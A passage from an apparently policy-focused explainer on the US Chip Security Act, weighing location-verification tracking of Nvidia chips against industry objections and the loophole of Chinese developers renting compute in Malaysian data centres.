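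Whether or not Foster remembers the conversation correctly, the claim that location checks are infeasible has become hard to defend, because Nvidia now requires customers to use a tool that verifies location. The industry's argument about scale is stronger. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that nobody can test a system worldwide without first deploying it, and pointed to working prototypes on the H100. The bill allows Commerce to begin with the regions and companies that pose the greatest risk, which would address much of the industry's concern.

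Fleet Intelligence is weaker evidence on security. The software works on 100,000 chips whose owners agreed to run it, but that doesn't show whether a state laboratory could fake a reply.

Critics also say that tracking would make the chips less safe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips, including those in allied countries. But software experts think Nvidia could add such checks without weakening its products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). A badly written check could let attackers in, but it gives nobody the power to stop a chip, so the danger is smaller than the one Nvidia described in its case against kill switches.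 Huizenga's text also requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs stronger mechanisms.

Cost was another early complaint. The estimates support the sponsors on pings, but audits and delays would cost more. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under Commerce's latest rules. He was still willing to promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

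His offer is close to what the bill's supporters hope for. Brass and Aarne argue that tracking could reduce the need for export bans and permits that cover whole countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the bill would protect American industry and jobs and limit China's access to computing power. So far the government has added tracking and country-wide restrictions together. The bill lets Commerce waive the tracking requirement if it finds that tracking makes trade with Malaysia too burdensome for American firms to compete with foreign chipmakers, but it must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

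### Missing chips and rented chips

If the Act were in force and a server with eight chips was smuggled from a data centre in Johor to China, the chips would miss their next ping. The exporter would have to report this if Commerce's final rules include the reporting duty that the bill suggests. Investigators might trace the buyer and prosecute whoever sold the server, and Nvidia might refuse the data centre's next order. These risks are a deterrent to a company that hopes to stay in business, but the chips would still work at full speed for as long as their new owner could keep them running.

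A renewable licence would stop these chips from working, but it would not prevent the use of rented ones. If a Chinese developer logs in to a data centre in Malaysia and trains a model there, the chips are where they should be and respond to pings within a few milliseconds. Their owner is an approved customer, so the issuer renews the licences. Scott complained about this use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

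The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said its November 2026 rule on shipments to Indonesia, Brazil and those three countries was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the rule explicit authority in law. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate the rental of remote computing itself, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

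A licence could support such a rule if the issuer made renewal depend on whom the data centre served. The issuer would then need reliable evidence of who the customers were, because they can sign up through a shell company in a permitted country as easily as smugglers can buy chips through one. Refusing renewal could also penalise other customers. If one forbidden customer rented 500 chips in a data centre of 10,000 and the issuer cut off the whole site, the other 9,500 chips would stop too.
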